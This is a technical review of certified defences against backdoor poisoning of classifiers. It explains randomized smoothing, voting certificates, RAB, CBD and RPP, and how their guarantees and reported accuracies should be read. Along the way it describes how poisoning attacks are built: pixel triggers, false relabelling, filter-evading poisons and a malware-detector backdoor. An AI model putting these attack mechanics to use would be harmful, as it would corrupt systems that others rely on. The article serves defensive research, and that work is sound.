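# Certified defences against backdoored training data: how the guarantee is stated, computed and reported for neural networks, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers

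## Backdoor attacks and what a certificate adds

In a backdoor attack, the attacker corrupts a machine learning model's training data by planting a chosen pattern, the trigger, in some of the examples. The trained model then misclassifies inputs that carry the trigger and handles all other inputs normally. A certified defence proves that, for a given input and a stated limit on what the attacker may change, no attack within the limit can alter the prediction. The proof is called a certificate and the limit is the attack budget. Most published work concerns image classifiers, which assign each image to one of a fixed set of classes.

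The threat arises because many organisations cannot afford to gather and label their own data, so they collect it from outside sources. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 100 papers on corrupted training data, cites an industry survey in which such corruption was the largest security concern in deploying machine learning.

### One bright pixel

The simplest case is in *BadNets*, where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) attacked a classifier for MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Their trigger was a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every clean image. They picked training images at random and added copies with the bright pixel and a false label. For example, a 1 with the pixel was labelled as a 5. They then trained a standard network on the combined set.

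Gu and colleagues repeated the attack for all 90 pairs of true digit and false label. On images with the bright pixel, the network returned the attacker's label at least 99.91% of the time. On clean images, its error rate was never more than 0.17% above that of an honestly trained network, so a buyer who tested it only on those images would not notice the backdoor.

Training reinforces any feature that predicts the labels, and the corner pixel predicts the false label perfectly. Gu and colleagues found filters in the network's first layer that appeared to be dedicated to detecting the trigger. They also attacked street-sign classifiers, using triggers about the size of a Post-it note, and their networks classified more than 90% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. The digit attack succeeded with thousands of triggered images, which made up 10% of the MNIST training set. Gu and colleagues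 assumed that the attacker could also adjust the training settings.

Because the attacker changes labels, this is a dirty-label attack. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images keep plausible labels, so a person who checks images against labels finds no mistake. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe how attackers carry out clean-label attacks by altering the images to manipulate the model's internal representation of them.

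A backdoor attacker changes both the training set and the test input, and a defence has to account for both changes. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes only the test input, making a small, calculated change to an image to fool a model trained without interference. Poisoning without a trigger changes only the training set, and Cinà and colleagues distinguish two kinds: indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to raise the error on clean test inputs in general, and targeted poisoning, which aims at a few particular clean inputs.

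### Why filters were not enough

Poisoned data can evade the obvious defence, which is to screen the training data and discard examples that look odd. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks to get past such screening, and all three evaded common anomaly detectors, including those based on nearest neighbours, training loss or singular-value decomposition. With 3% poisoned data, Koh and colleagues raised the test error of a spam filter from 3% to 24%. Many older attacks failed against the same detectors, so a defender who had tested only against the older attacks would have concluded that the screening worked.

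Koh and colleagues' attacks use no trigger, but defences against backdoors have had the same problem. Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the trained model, fails when the trigger varies in size, shape or position, according to work cited in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2020). Abbasi and colleagues report a similar weakness in defences that assume one trigger for all images, because an attacker can train a generator to produce a different trigger for each. Wang and colleagues expected a "cat-and-mouse game" and sought proofs to avoid it.

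A certificate covers every change within the budget, whatever method the attacker uses, even one that nobody has invented yet. It guarantees nothing about larger changes. Most certification methods are also conservative. They either prove that the prediction is safe or give no result, so a missing certificate does not show that an attack exists.

### How a changed example reaches the prediction

A neural network passes its input through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple non-linear function. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total error over the training examples. Every example contributes to that total, so changing one example can shift all the weights and therefore the prediction on any input. Tracking this influence exactly through a long training run is so hard that most certificates for networks are computed without doing so.

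A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, while penalising training examples that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. Only those examples and the ones on the edge of the gap, called support vectors, determine the boundary. Changing a training example can therefore move the boundary used for every test input, but only if the example was a support vector or becomes one.

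A k-nearest-neighbour classifier does almost no training beyond storing the examples. To classify a test input, it finds the k stored examples most similar to that input and returns their majority label. Changing one stored example can affect the prediction only if that example was among the k before the change or is among them afterwards, and it changes at most one of the k votes.

### Measuring the size of a change

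A budget is usually measured with one of four norms, each of which reduces a list of changes to one number. L0 is the number of values that changed. L1 is the sum of the sizes of the changes. L2 is the square root of the sum of their squares, which is ordinary straight-line distance. L-infinity is the size of the largest change. For a four-pixel image with brightness from 0 to 1, the norms are as follows.

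| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +0.3, −0.4, 0, 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Which triggers count as small depends on the norm. A single bright pixel is the smallest possible change in L0 but a large one in L-infinity, whereas a faint tint over the whole picture is large in L0 and small in L-infinity. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an L2 change of 1.0 to a photograph could alter one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

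The same arithmetic applies to a whole training set, treated as one long list of numbers. Turning one dark pixel fully bright in each of 100 training images changes the set by 100 in L0 and 10 in L2.

### Votes and noise

Two ideas lie behind most certificates. The first is a majority vote with a margin. Suppose a defender splits the training set into 100 separate parts, trains one model on each, and has the models vote on a test image. Seventy vote for "7" and thirty for "1". Each training example is in only one part, so changing it can affect only one model and switch at most one vote, which would reduce the lead of 40 by two. After 19 changed examples, the count is at worst 51 to 49, and "7" still wins. The defender doesn't need to know how the individual models, called base models, respond to bad data. However, the guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't alter the test image, because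 a trigger added to it reaches all 100 models at once.

The other idea, called randomized smoothing, is to add random noise to the input. It began as a defence against evasion attacks. The defender makes many noisy copies of an image, classifies each one, and returns the most frequent answer. Cohen and colleagues write that the large random changes "drown out" the small adversarial ones. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change, noisy copies of the original and altered images have nearly the same distribution, so the share of votes for each answer cannot differ by much.

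They made this exact for Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p_A be the probability that the base classifier returns the most likely class on a noisy copy, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed prediction then cannot change for any alteration whose L2 size is below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. R is the certified radius.

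The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with the known probabilities. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change, and the change lowers the top class's probability from p_A to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − size/σ). If σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.9, a change of L2 size 0.3 can lower the probability from 90% to 75% at worst. The change must reach a size of 0.64 to lower it to one half, where the vote could change. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius is tight, meaning that no larger radius is provable if the defender knows only these probabilities about the classifier.

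More noise gives a larger radius but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was 67% accurate on unaltered images, and one with σ = 1.00 was 44% accurate.

Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, point out that the same principle covers an entire randomized dataset as well as a single noisy image, because the stability comes from the averaging and depends mainly on how consistent the base function's outputs are around the input. For a backdoor defence, the base function is the whole procedure of training a model and applying it to a test image. The defender repeatedly randomizes the training set with fresh noise, trains a model on it and records the prediction as a vote, so each vote requires a training run.

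### From counted votes to certified accuracy

The radius formula needs probabilities, which the defender must estimate from vote counts. If 92 of 100 noisy runs return "7", the true probability might be 92%, but it might also be 85%. The defender therefore replaces the observed share with a lower confidence bound, which is the lowest probability at which the chance of getting at least that many votes for "7" is a small value α, often 0.001. The bound is about 80% for 92 votes out of 100 and about 91% for 9,200 out of 10,000. A certificate computed this way is wrong with a probability of at most α. If the votes are too close to prove a majority, the defence abstains, meaning it returns no answer.

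Even when all n runs agree, the number of runs limits the radius that can be certified. If the true probability is p, all n runs agree with probability pⁿ, so the lower bound on p is the value for which pⁿ equals α. With α = 0.001, the bound is 93.3% after 100 runs and 99.93% after 10,000. In the two-class Gaussian case, these bounds give radii of about 1.5σ and 3.2σ, the largest that those numbers of runs can certify. For an evasion defence, 10,000 runs means classifying 10,000 noisy copies of one image, whereas a backdoor defence has to train 10,000 models, though it can use the same models for every test image.

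Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which the certificate holds at a stated budget. If a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly and 500 of those have a certified radius of at least 0.5, its certified accuracy at 0.5 is 50%. Empirical robust accuracy is measured under particular attacks, so a stronger attack might lower it. For the same model, images and budget, accuracy under the worst possible attack is at least the certified accuracy and at most the empirical robust accuracy.

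### The first certificates against backdoors

Both early studies date from 2020. Wang and colleagues tested whether smoothing could work at all. They took only the digits 1 and 7 from MNIST, reduced every pixel to black or white, and used 100 images for training and 1,000 for testing. Their noise left each pixel and label unchanged with probability 0.9 and flipped it otherwise. They trained 10,000 small networks on noisy copies of the training set and set the confidence level at 99.9%. For 36% of the test images, they could guarantee a correct answer when an attacker changes at most two values in total across the training pixels, the training labels and the pixels of the test image.

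That is a very small budget. To poison a single training image using the method of Gu and colleagues, an attacker must change one pixel and the label, and placing the trigger on the test image changes another pixel, for a total of three changes. The 36% is also low for a two-class task. A classifier that always predicts "1", whatever its training data, is immune to every attack and would reach a certified accuracy of roughly 50%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the approach was feasible in theory but that existing smoothing methods had limited effectiveness.

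Other researchers were extending smoothing to training data at the same time. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) generalises the technique beyond continuous data and Gaussian noise, and applies it to attacks that change only training labels. In *RAB* (2020, published 2023), Weber, Xu and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images and reported certified accuracy for neural networks and nearest-neighbour classifiers on several datasets. They call RAB the first certified defence against backdoors and say the paper by Wang and colleagues contains no evaluation, although it does report the MNIST experiment.

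## Stating what the attacker may change and what is guaranteed

Wang and colleagues limited the total number of changed values across the training set and the test image, whereas Weber and colleagues, who developed RAB, limited the combined L2 size of the changes to the training images. They also proved different things about the prediction, so Wang and colleagues' 36% certified accuracy is not comparable with any figure for RAB. Readers can interpret a certified figure only if the defender states the attack budget and which two predictions the certificate proves equal.

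### Four limits on the attacker

Rose and Oprea write a budget as a threat vector of four numbers, ρ = (m, ε_f, ε_l, ε_te). An attack is within the budget only if it stays within all four limits.

| Component | What it limits |
|---|---|
| m | The number of training examples that the attacker changes |
| ε_f | The size of the change to the features of each such example (for an image, its pixels) |
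| ε_l | The size of the change to the label of each such example |
| ε_te | The size of the change to the test input, which is the size of the trigger |

The usual distance between two labels is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ, so ε_l = 0 restricts the attacker to clean-label attacks and ε_l = 1 allows any false label. Setting ε_f = ∞ lets the attacker replace a training image with any other image, and ε_te = 0 prevents the attacker from altering the test input.

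Several earlier budgets fit this form. In the 2020 work on label-flipping attacks, the budget is (m, 0, 1, 0), because the attacker changes only labels. For bagging, which trains each base model on a random sample of the training set, the budget is (m, ∞, 1, 0).

Some defences set a single limit on changes to features and labels combined. BagFlip (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) treats the label as one more feature. A limit of three pixel changes and one label change becomes a limit of four changes of either kind, so the attacker could change four pixels. Rose and Oprea show that the certificates are still the same as under separate limits if pixels and labels have the same number of possible values and the defender randomizes both in the same way. Black-and-white images of ten digits don't meet this condition, and BagFlip cannot certify against dirty-label attacks on them.

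The sizes ε_f and ε_te also need a norm, and converting a limit from one norm to another loosens it. If each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image may change by 0.1, the L-infinity size is 0.1 but the L2 size can reach 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. An L2 certificate would have to cover every change of L2 size up to 2.8, including many that the original limit rules out. An L2 limit can't be usefully converted to L0, because even a tiny L2 limit lets the attacker alter every pixel slightly.

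RAB's budget is a single limit on the L2 size of all the changes to the training images taken together, so it does not fit the four-part form exactly. If an attacker changes m images by ε_f each, the total is ε_f√m, and a RAB certificate for that total covers the attack. The same certificate also covers attacks that the four-part budget excludes. For example, a total of 0.775 allows a change of 0.1 to each of 60 images, or of about 0.003 to each of 60,000.

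Most papers report a single radius, such as the largest m for which the certificate holds. Rose and Oprea instead define the robustness region as the set of all threat vectors that leave the prediction on a given input unchanged. A certificate for one vector also covers every vector that is no larger in any component, so a few points on the edge of the region can summarize much of it.

A claim that a classifier withstands 1% poisoned data is incomplete without ε_f, because the number of corrupted examples that can be certified depends on how much each one may change. Rose and Oprea certified MNIST classifiers against clean-label attacks without a trigger by adding Gaussian noise to the training images. When they limited the L2 change per image to 1, they could certify substantially more corrupted examples than with no limit. At a limit of 2, the advantage had almost disappeared.

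### Replacing, inserting and deleting

In Rose and Oprea's budget, the attacker may replace training examples but not insert or delete any, so the size of the training set stays constant. This budget does not cover the digit attack as Gu and colleagues carried it out, because they kept the original images and added poisoned copies. It also does not cover an outside supplier who contributes extra images.

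Other certificates count insertions and deletions. A replacement is one deletion plus one insertion, so a certificate for ten insertions and deletions in total covers five replacements. A certificate for five replacements does not cover every set of ten insertions and deletions, because it applies only to training sets of the original size.

Whether the attacker may insert or only replace examples affects how a defender should divide the data in a voting defence. If the defender deals the examples out in turn to 100 parts, replacing one example changes one part, but inserting one at the top of the list moves every later example to a different part and may affect all 100 models. The defender can avoid this by assigning each example by a hash, a number computed from the example's content. An insertion then changes only one part, but a replacement can change two, because the old example leaves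 one part and the new example may join another. Rose and Oprea therefore allow for up to 2m changed parts when an attacker replaces m examples in a hashed partition.

Whether a certificate must allow insertions or deletions also depends on which training set it is computed from. Researchers often start from a clean training set and certify against changes an attacker could make to it. In practice, a defender has only the training set they received, which may already be poisoned, and needs the certificate to cover the unknown clean set. For replacements, the budget is the same in both cases, since undoing a number of replacements takes the same number of replacements. But if the attacker inserted 60 images, the defender needs a certificate that allows 60 deletions, because the clean set is the received set with those images removed.

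### What RAB guarantees

Let h(x, D) be the prediction on input x by a model trained on dataset D. The attacker chooses a trigger Ω, adds a pattern δ_i to each of r training images, and replaces their labels with false labels ỹ_i. Weber and colleagues write the poisoned training set as

D_BD(Ω) = {(x_i + δ_i, ỹ_i) for i = 1, …, r} ∪ {(x_i, y_i) for i = r + 1, …, n}.

The attack succeeds on a test image x if h(x + Ω, D_BD(Ω)) is the attacker's chosen class. The goal of the defence is

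h(x + Ω, D_BD(Ω)) = h(x + Ω, D_BD(∅)),

where D_BD(∅) is the same training set with every δ_i equal to zero. RAB guarantees this equality when the combined L2 size of the patterns is below a radius R, which the defender computes from the votes of models trained on noisy copies of the data.

Setting δ_i to zero in the first equation shows what the reference training set contains:

D_BD(∅) = {(x_i, ỹ_i) for i = 1, …, r} ∪ {(x_i, y_i) for i = r + 1, …, n}.

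RAB's guarantee compares a model trained on the backdoored images with one trained on clean versions of them. Both training sets contain the r false labels, and both models are tested on x + Ω, which includes the trigger. RAB therefore proves that the pattern in the training images did not change the prediction. It does not prove that the false labels or the trigger in the test image had no effect.

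An extreme case shows the gap in label protection. Suppose an attacker relabels every 7 in the training set as a 1 and adds a faint trigger to one of them. A model trained without the trigger still learns to classify every 7 as a 1, so RAB could certify "1" with a large radius for a triggered 7. This image would not count towards certified accuracy, because the answer is wrong. But a defender who has deployed the model doesn't know the true label, so they would see the certified "1" without being able to tell that it is wrong.

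Weber and colleagues acknowledge that their system can still be vulnerable to label flipping, which they describe as a separate attack that leaves the features unchanged. The equations show that the limitation also applies to dirty-label backdoor attacks, which also contain false labels. When Weber and colleagues write that a certified model predicts "as if it were trained on the clean training set", "clean" can refer only to the images.

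The guarantee has a different gap at test time, when a trigger can change the prediction of a model whose training data was never poisoned, for instance by covering the stroke that distinguishes a 7 from a 1. RAB's comparison leaves out this kind of attack, called an evasion attack. The general theorem behind RAB allows changes to both the training set and the test image, but the RAB certificate that Weber and colleagues derive from it covers only changes to the training images. RAB also adds noise to test images, but this noise is a fixed function of each trained model and improves accuracy without extending the guarantee to the trigger.

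RAB's guarantee is still useful because a backdoor works only if the model learns to link the trigger to the false label, and it cannot learn this link from training images without the trigger. A few false labels may do little harm by themselves, but the certificate does not prove this.

### Stronger guarantees

A defence can instead guarantee that the prediction on a fixed input survives any m corrupted training examples. If S is the original training set, the guarantee is

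h(x, S′) = h(x, S)

for every S′ that differs from S in at most m examples. Voting over separate parts and bagging both give guarantees of this kind. Because the attacker may change the labels as well as the images, the reference model is one trained on correctly labelled data, or at least on whatever labels the data had before the attack.

The input x is the same on both sides, but it may be a triggered image. The defender can count the votes for that image and compute a certificate, which proves that the poisoned training data did not change the answer. The trigger could still have caused a model trained on S to misclassify the image. A certificate for the clean version of an image does not cover the triggered version. Published certified accuracies usually concern clean images, so they do not measure how often a defence could certify triggered ones.

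A joint guarantee covers the changes to the training set and the test image together:

h(x′, S′) = h(x, S)

for every S′ and x′ within the threat vector. If the model trained on the original data classifies the unaltered image correctly, no attack within the budget can cause an error on that image. Of the three guarantees, only this one rules out a successful backdoor attack on a given image in full.

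### One attack under the three guarantees

Suppose a training set has 60,000 images of digits. An attacker takes 60 images of a 7, adds a trigger of L2 size 0.1 to each and relabels them as 1. The attacker later adds the same trigger to a new image of a 7. The threat vector is (60, 0.1, 1, 0.1). The trigger is faint, with a tenth of the L2 size of one fully bright pixel. Weber and colleagues used the same size in their main experiments.

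In each case, the certificate proves that the prediction on the triggered 7 by the model trained on poisoned data equals a reference prediction.

| Guarantee | Test image in the reference prediction | Training set in the reference prediction |
|---|---|---|
| RAB | The triggered 7 | Clean images, with the 60 false labels |
| Any 60 corrupted training examples | The triggered 7 | Original images and labels |
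| Training and test changes together | The unaltered 7 | Original images and labels |

For RAB, the changes to the training images have a combined size of 0.1 × √60 = 0.775, so the certified radius must be larger. With two classes and noise of standard deviation 0.5, the defender must show that about 94% of the votes go to the same class. If the certified answer is "1", the defender can conclude that the pattern in the training images did not cause it, but the 60 false labels might have.

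The guarantee against 60 corrupted examples does not depend on the size of the trigger. A defender who uses voting over separate parts of the training data needs a lead of more than 120 votes on the triggered image, because each replaced example can reduce the lead by two. This is impossible with 100 models but may be possible with 1,000, each trained on 60 images. If the certified answer is "1", the defence would also have returned "1" for the triggered image had it been trained on the original data. In that case, either the trigger works as an evasion attack or the model would misclassify this 7 even without the trigger.

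The joint guarantee also rules out the evasion attack, and the trigger on one test image adds little to the L2 size of the changes. If the defender adds the same Gaussian noise to the test image as to the training images, the combined size rises from 0.775 to √(60 × 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.781. But a certificate for this total covers only the threat vector (60, 0.1, 0, 0.1), because the noise affects only the images. To cover the relabelling as well, the defender must also randomize the labels, or train each model on a random sample so small that it probably contains none of the 60 poisoned images. Rose and Oprea combine these forms of randomness in one certificate.

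### Certifying that a model contains a backdoor

All three guarantees require the defender to control the training. A company that downloads a finished model has no such control and may never see the training data. It can only inspect the model, so a certificate would instead have to guarantee that the inspection will find any backdoor of a certain kind.

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) introduced the first certified detector of backdoored models. The attacker controls the whole training process and is therefore stronger than the attacker in the other certified defences. The defender has the model and a small set of clean images. The method assumes that a backdoor has one trigger and one target class.

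The test relies on the trigger being small enough to escape notice and still working when the image is noisy, which attackers usually want. If both hold, the model assigns a large region around the triggered image to the target class, and that region is close to the original image. Adding noise to the original image will then often push it into the target class.

To measure this, Xiang and colleagues take one image from each of the K classes, make 1,024 noisy copies of each image, and record the share of copies that the model assigns to each class. They average these shares over the K images, and the largest average is the model's score, called the local dominant probability. In a model with four classes, if all the noisy copies keep their original class, each average is 25%, and so is the score. If a backdoor sends 40% of the noisy copies from the other three classes to class 4, and class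 4's own copies stay there, the average for class 4 is (40 + 40 + 40 + 100)/4 = 55%, which becomes the score.

The defender also needs to know which scores are normal. Xiang and colleagues train up to 100 clean "shadow models" on the small clean set and compute their scores. They then apply a conformal test, which ranks the inspected model's score among the shadow scores. With 100 shadow models and a significance level of 5%, the test raises an alarm if the inspected model's score is higher than at least 95 of the shadow scores. Shadow models trained on so little data sometimes have unusually high scores, so the defender may treat the highest ones as outliers. If the defender assumes 20 outliers, a model needs to exceed only 76 of the 100 scores to raise an alarm.

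Let s be the score above which the test raises an alarm. Let Δ be the largest L2 change that the trigger makes to any of the K images, and let π be the trigger's robustness, the lowest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that the model still assigns to the target class. The test is guaranteed to detect the backdoor if

Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The proof uses the same bound as randomized smoothing but in reverse: it starts from the triggered image and shows that the target class must remain common around the original image. For σ = 1, s = 0.4 and π = 0.9, the guarantee covers triggers up to an L2 size of about 1.53.

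A trigger that is more robust to noise is easier to detect with a guarantee. The defender cannot evaluate the inequality for a particular attack, because Δ and π depend on an unknown trigger. When there is no alarm, the guarantee excludes only backdoors that satisfy the inequality. The model might still contain a backdoor whose trigger is larger or less robust to noise.

A detector that raises an alarm for every model would catch every backdoor, so Xiang and colleagues also prove a bound on the false-alarm rate. The bound assumes that shadow models tend to score higher than properly trained clean models, which they confirmed on all four of their datasets. With many shadow models and a 5% significance level, the bound approaches 5% if the defender assumes no outliers. If the defender treats 20% of the shadow scores as outliers, it approaches 24%, a high rate for someone who inspects many clean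 models.

The experiments used 50 backdoored models trained for each dataset, with random triggers of L2 size at most 0.75, and included only attacks that worked on at least 90% of triggered images.

| Dataset | Guaranteed detections | Actual detections | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (road signs) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
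| TinyImageNet (small photographs, 200 classes) | 40% | 72% | 10% |

The percentages in the second column are shares of attacks, not of test images, so they can't be compared with certified accuracy. Each is the highest result across a range of noise levels and outlier settings. In another experiment, the team chose the noise level from the shadow models alone and used the square patch from BadNets as the trigger. With the assumed share of outliers set to 20%, the guarantee covered 15% of attacks on GTSRB, 65% on SVHN and 25% on CIFAR-10. The team attributes the low rates to the size of the patch. The false alarm rate on CIFAR-10 was 25%.

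CBD cannot detect WaNet, an attack whose subtle trigger is different for every image. However, when Xiang and colleagues applied randomized smoothing to the test images, WaNet's success rate fell quickly with little loss of accuracy on clean images. They suggest that detection and robustness certificates together might eventually cover all backdoor attacks, because a backdoor would be either strong enough to detect or weak enough to disable. Nobody has proved this. A proof would have to show that the robustness guarantee covers every attack that the detection guarantee does not, and the two currently use different assumptions about who controls the training.

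### Certifying that a training example is poisoned

*RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to individual training examples. The defender has the suspect training set and a small clean set, and wants to remove the poisoned examples before training the final model. Unlike CBD, the method assumes the attacker can poison the data but cannot interfere with training.

The defender first trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, long enough for it to learn any backdoor. The defender then makes several noisy copies of each example and measures the largest change in any of the model's class probabilities for each copy. The example's score is the average of these changes. If noise changes the probabilities of three classes from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), that copy contributes 0.3. Poisoned examples tend to have low scores because the trigger keeps the prediction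 stable. The defender sets a threshold using a conformal test on the clean set and discards examples that score at or below it.

Lin and colleagues designed RPP for training sets in which some classes are much larger than others. They poisoned images from the smaller classes of MNIST and relabelled them as the largest class. An existing detector based on clustering found 61.8% of the poisoned images when the largest class was twice the size of the smallest, but only 0.1% when it was 200 times the size. RPP tests each example by its own response to noise, so it depends less on statistics for whole classes. Lin and colleagues derive a condition under which RPP is guaranteed to detect a poisoned example, and a probabilistic upper bound on its false positive rate.

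Guaranteed detection does not certify later predictions, because poisoned examples that fail the condition may remain in the training set. If a defender filters the data before using a voting defence, the vote count alone no longer gives a valid certificate. The filter's preliminary model depends on the whole training set, so changing one example could change which others the filter removes, and these could belong to many different parts. A valid certificate would have to treat the filter as part of the training procedure, for example by running a separate filter within each part.

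## Choosing datasets, backdoor patterns and baselines

A certified accuracy of 60% can be a strong result on one dataset and worse than always predicting the most common class on another. Researchers who certify defences against backdoors have mostly used the following datasets.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Labelled training examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Greyscale handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels | 10 | 60,000 |
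| MNIST-17 | The 1s and 7s from MNIST | 2 | 13,007 |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs of animals and vehicles, 32 × 32 pixels | 10 | 50,000 |
| CIFAR10-02 | The aeroplanes and birds from CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10,000 |
| ImageNette | Larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes | 10 | About 9,500 |
| Spambase | Emails, each described by 57 numbers | 2 | 4,601 in total |
| EMBER | Windows programs, each described by over 2,000 numbers | 2 | 600,000 |

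MNIST is the easiest of the ten-class image sets. Most pixels are almost black or almost white, so a model can still recognise a digit after the defender has added a lot of noise. A defence that fails on MNIST is unlikely to work elsewhere, but success there is weak evidence that it will work on photographs. CIFAR-10 is harder because noise hides the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. ImageNette tests whether a method can handle high resolution, although its classes, such as parachutes and golf balls, are easy to tell apart.

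Spambase and EMBER test whether a method works outside images. Most Spambase features are word frequencies in percent, but a few are lengths of runs of capital letters. A change of 0.1 can be large for a rare word and trivial for a run length, so an L2 budget on Spambase means little unless the defender explains how they scaled the features. About 61% of the emails are not spam, so a classifier that labels every email as not spam is about 61% accurate.

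EMBER covers malware detection, where attackers have an obvious motive. *PECAN* (Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2023) describes an attack that gives a few harmless programs unusual values for the features that most influence the detector. The detector learns to treat those values as a sign of harmless software, and the attacker then gives malware the same values. Existing empirical defences could not stop this attack when it poisoned only 0.1% of the training data. Zhang and colleagues also warn that defences that add noise to the training data have low accuracy on datasets that tolerate little noise, so a good result on MNIST may not carry over to EMBER.

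### Why small and two-class sets dominate

A randomized defence may need thousands of trained models for one row of a results table. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) completed 2,798 experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet for *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences. The experiments took more than 170 days of computing time, or about an hour and a half each. At that rate, 1,000 models would take two months. The defender can reuse the models for many test inputs, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the usual statistical correction allows only a fixed number of predictions before retraining.

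Keeping two classes shrinks the training set and makes the task simple enough for a small network. It also raises the scores, because a classifier that doesn't use its training data is immune to poisoning and is right about half the time with two balanced classes, compared with 10% of the time with ten.

The other reason is that a two-class set leaves out most of the confusing alternatives. Suppose ten-class models give an untidy 7 45% of their votes for "7", 40% for "9" and 15% for "1". With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the certified radius is 0.06σ. If the only classes are 1 and 7 and their votes keep the same proportions, "7" gets 75% and the radius is 0.67σ, more than ten times as large. Converting a two-class score into a ten-class score requires knowing how the votes would have split among all ten classes.

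The problem can arise within a single paper. In the main experiments of RAB, Weber and colleagues report accuracies on clean images of about 93% for MNIST and 57% for CIFAR. A table in the appendix lists over 99% for MNIST and up to 77% for CIFAR. The table does not give the number of classes, but the higher accuracies suggest a two-class task. *Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks*, the code repository for RAB, includes instructions for a two-class set of dogs against cats and mentions an unreleased set of dogs against fish.

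### RAB's protocol

The main experiments in RAB, which later work often refers to, used far smaller training sets than the dataset names suggest. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks on a sample of each dataset that included the poisoned images. They used 0.1% of MNIST (60 images), 0.1% of CIFAR-10 (50 images) and 1% of ImageNette (roughly 100 images). With so little data, even the undefended networks classified only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

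The certificate covers only changes to this sample. If the pretrained weights already contain a backdoor, every fine-tuned model starts with it, and they could all give the attacker's answer. A defender who follows this protocol therefore needs weights from a trusted source. Abad and colleagues note that people who download pretrained models often cannot see the data used to train them.

The same poisoning rate also covers far fewer images in the small sample. A 10% rate means 6,000 poisoned images in the full MNIST training set, but only six in the sample. If each trigger has an L2 size of 0.1, RAB has to cover a combined L2 size of 7.7 for 6,000 images and 0.24 for six.

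The certified radius cannot reach the first of these totals, because the number of models limits it. The table gives the maximum radius for each of RAB's image experiments, which used α = 0.001. It also gives the number of images with a trigger of size 0.1 that a certificate could cover if all the models agreed.

| Dataset | Images in the sample | σ | Models | Highest possible radius | Most poisoned images covered |
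|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 1.23 | All 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 0.2 | 1,000 | 0.49 | 24 |
| ImageNette | About 100 | 0.2 | 200 | 0.37 | 13 |

The MNIST ceiling would allow 151 poisoned images, more than the sample contains. In the full training set, 151 images would be only 0.25%. Any claim that a defence withstands a certain percentage of poisoned data should therefore include the number of images.

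RAB's main results tables omit the number of poisoned images. The commands in the code repository and the appendix experiments poison 2% or 10% of the data, which would be one image or six for the MNIST sample. Weber and colleagues define certified accuracy by comparing the radius for the combined change with the size of one trigger, which is the correct test for a single poisoned image. Their prediction algorithm instead divides the radius by √r, where r is the number of poisoned images. For a trigger of size 0.1, the required radius is 0.1 with one poisoned image and 0.24 with six, so readers cannot tell exactly which budget the published percentages refer to.

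### Trigger shape and size

Weber and colleagues used three triggers, each with an L2 norm of 0.1. The one-pixel trigger changes a pixel in the middle of the image, the four-pixel trigger changes four pixels, and the blended trigger adds a fixed pattern of random noise to the whole image. In a greyscale image with brightness from 0 to 1, this means changing the one pixel by 0.1 or each of the four by 0.05.

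The blended trigger is spread over all 784 pixels of an MNIST image and changes a typical pixel by 0.0036, less than one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the typical change is less than a tenth of a step. An attacker who supplied ordinary image files could not plant such a trigger, because rounding would erase it. The experiment is still a valid test of the mathematics, but a realistic blended trigger would have to be larger.

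RAB's certificate does not depend on the trigger's shape, because the radius formula contains only the vote shares and the noise level. The guarantee holds for a pixel, a noise pattern or a different trigger in every image, as long as the combined change is smaller than the radius. By contrast, an L0 limit of four changed values on greyscale images covers the one-pixel and four-pixel triggers but not the blended trigger.

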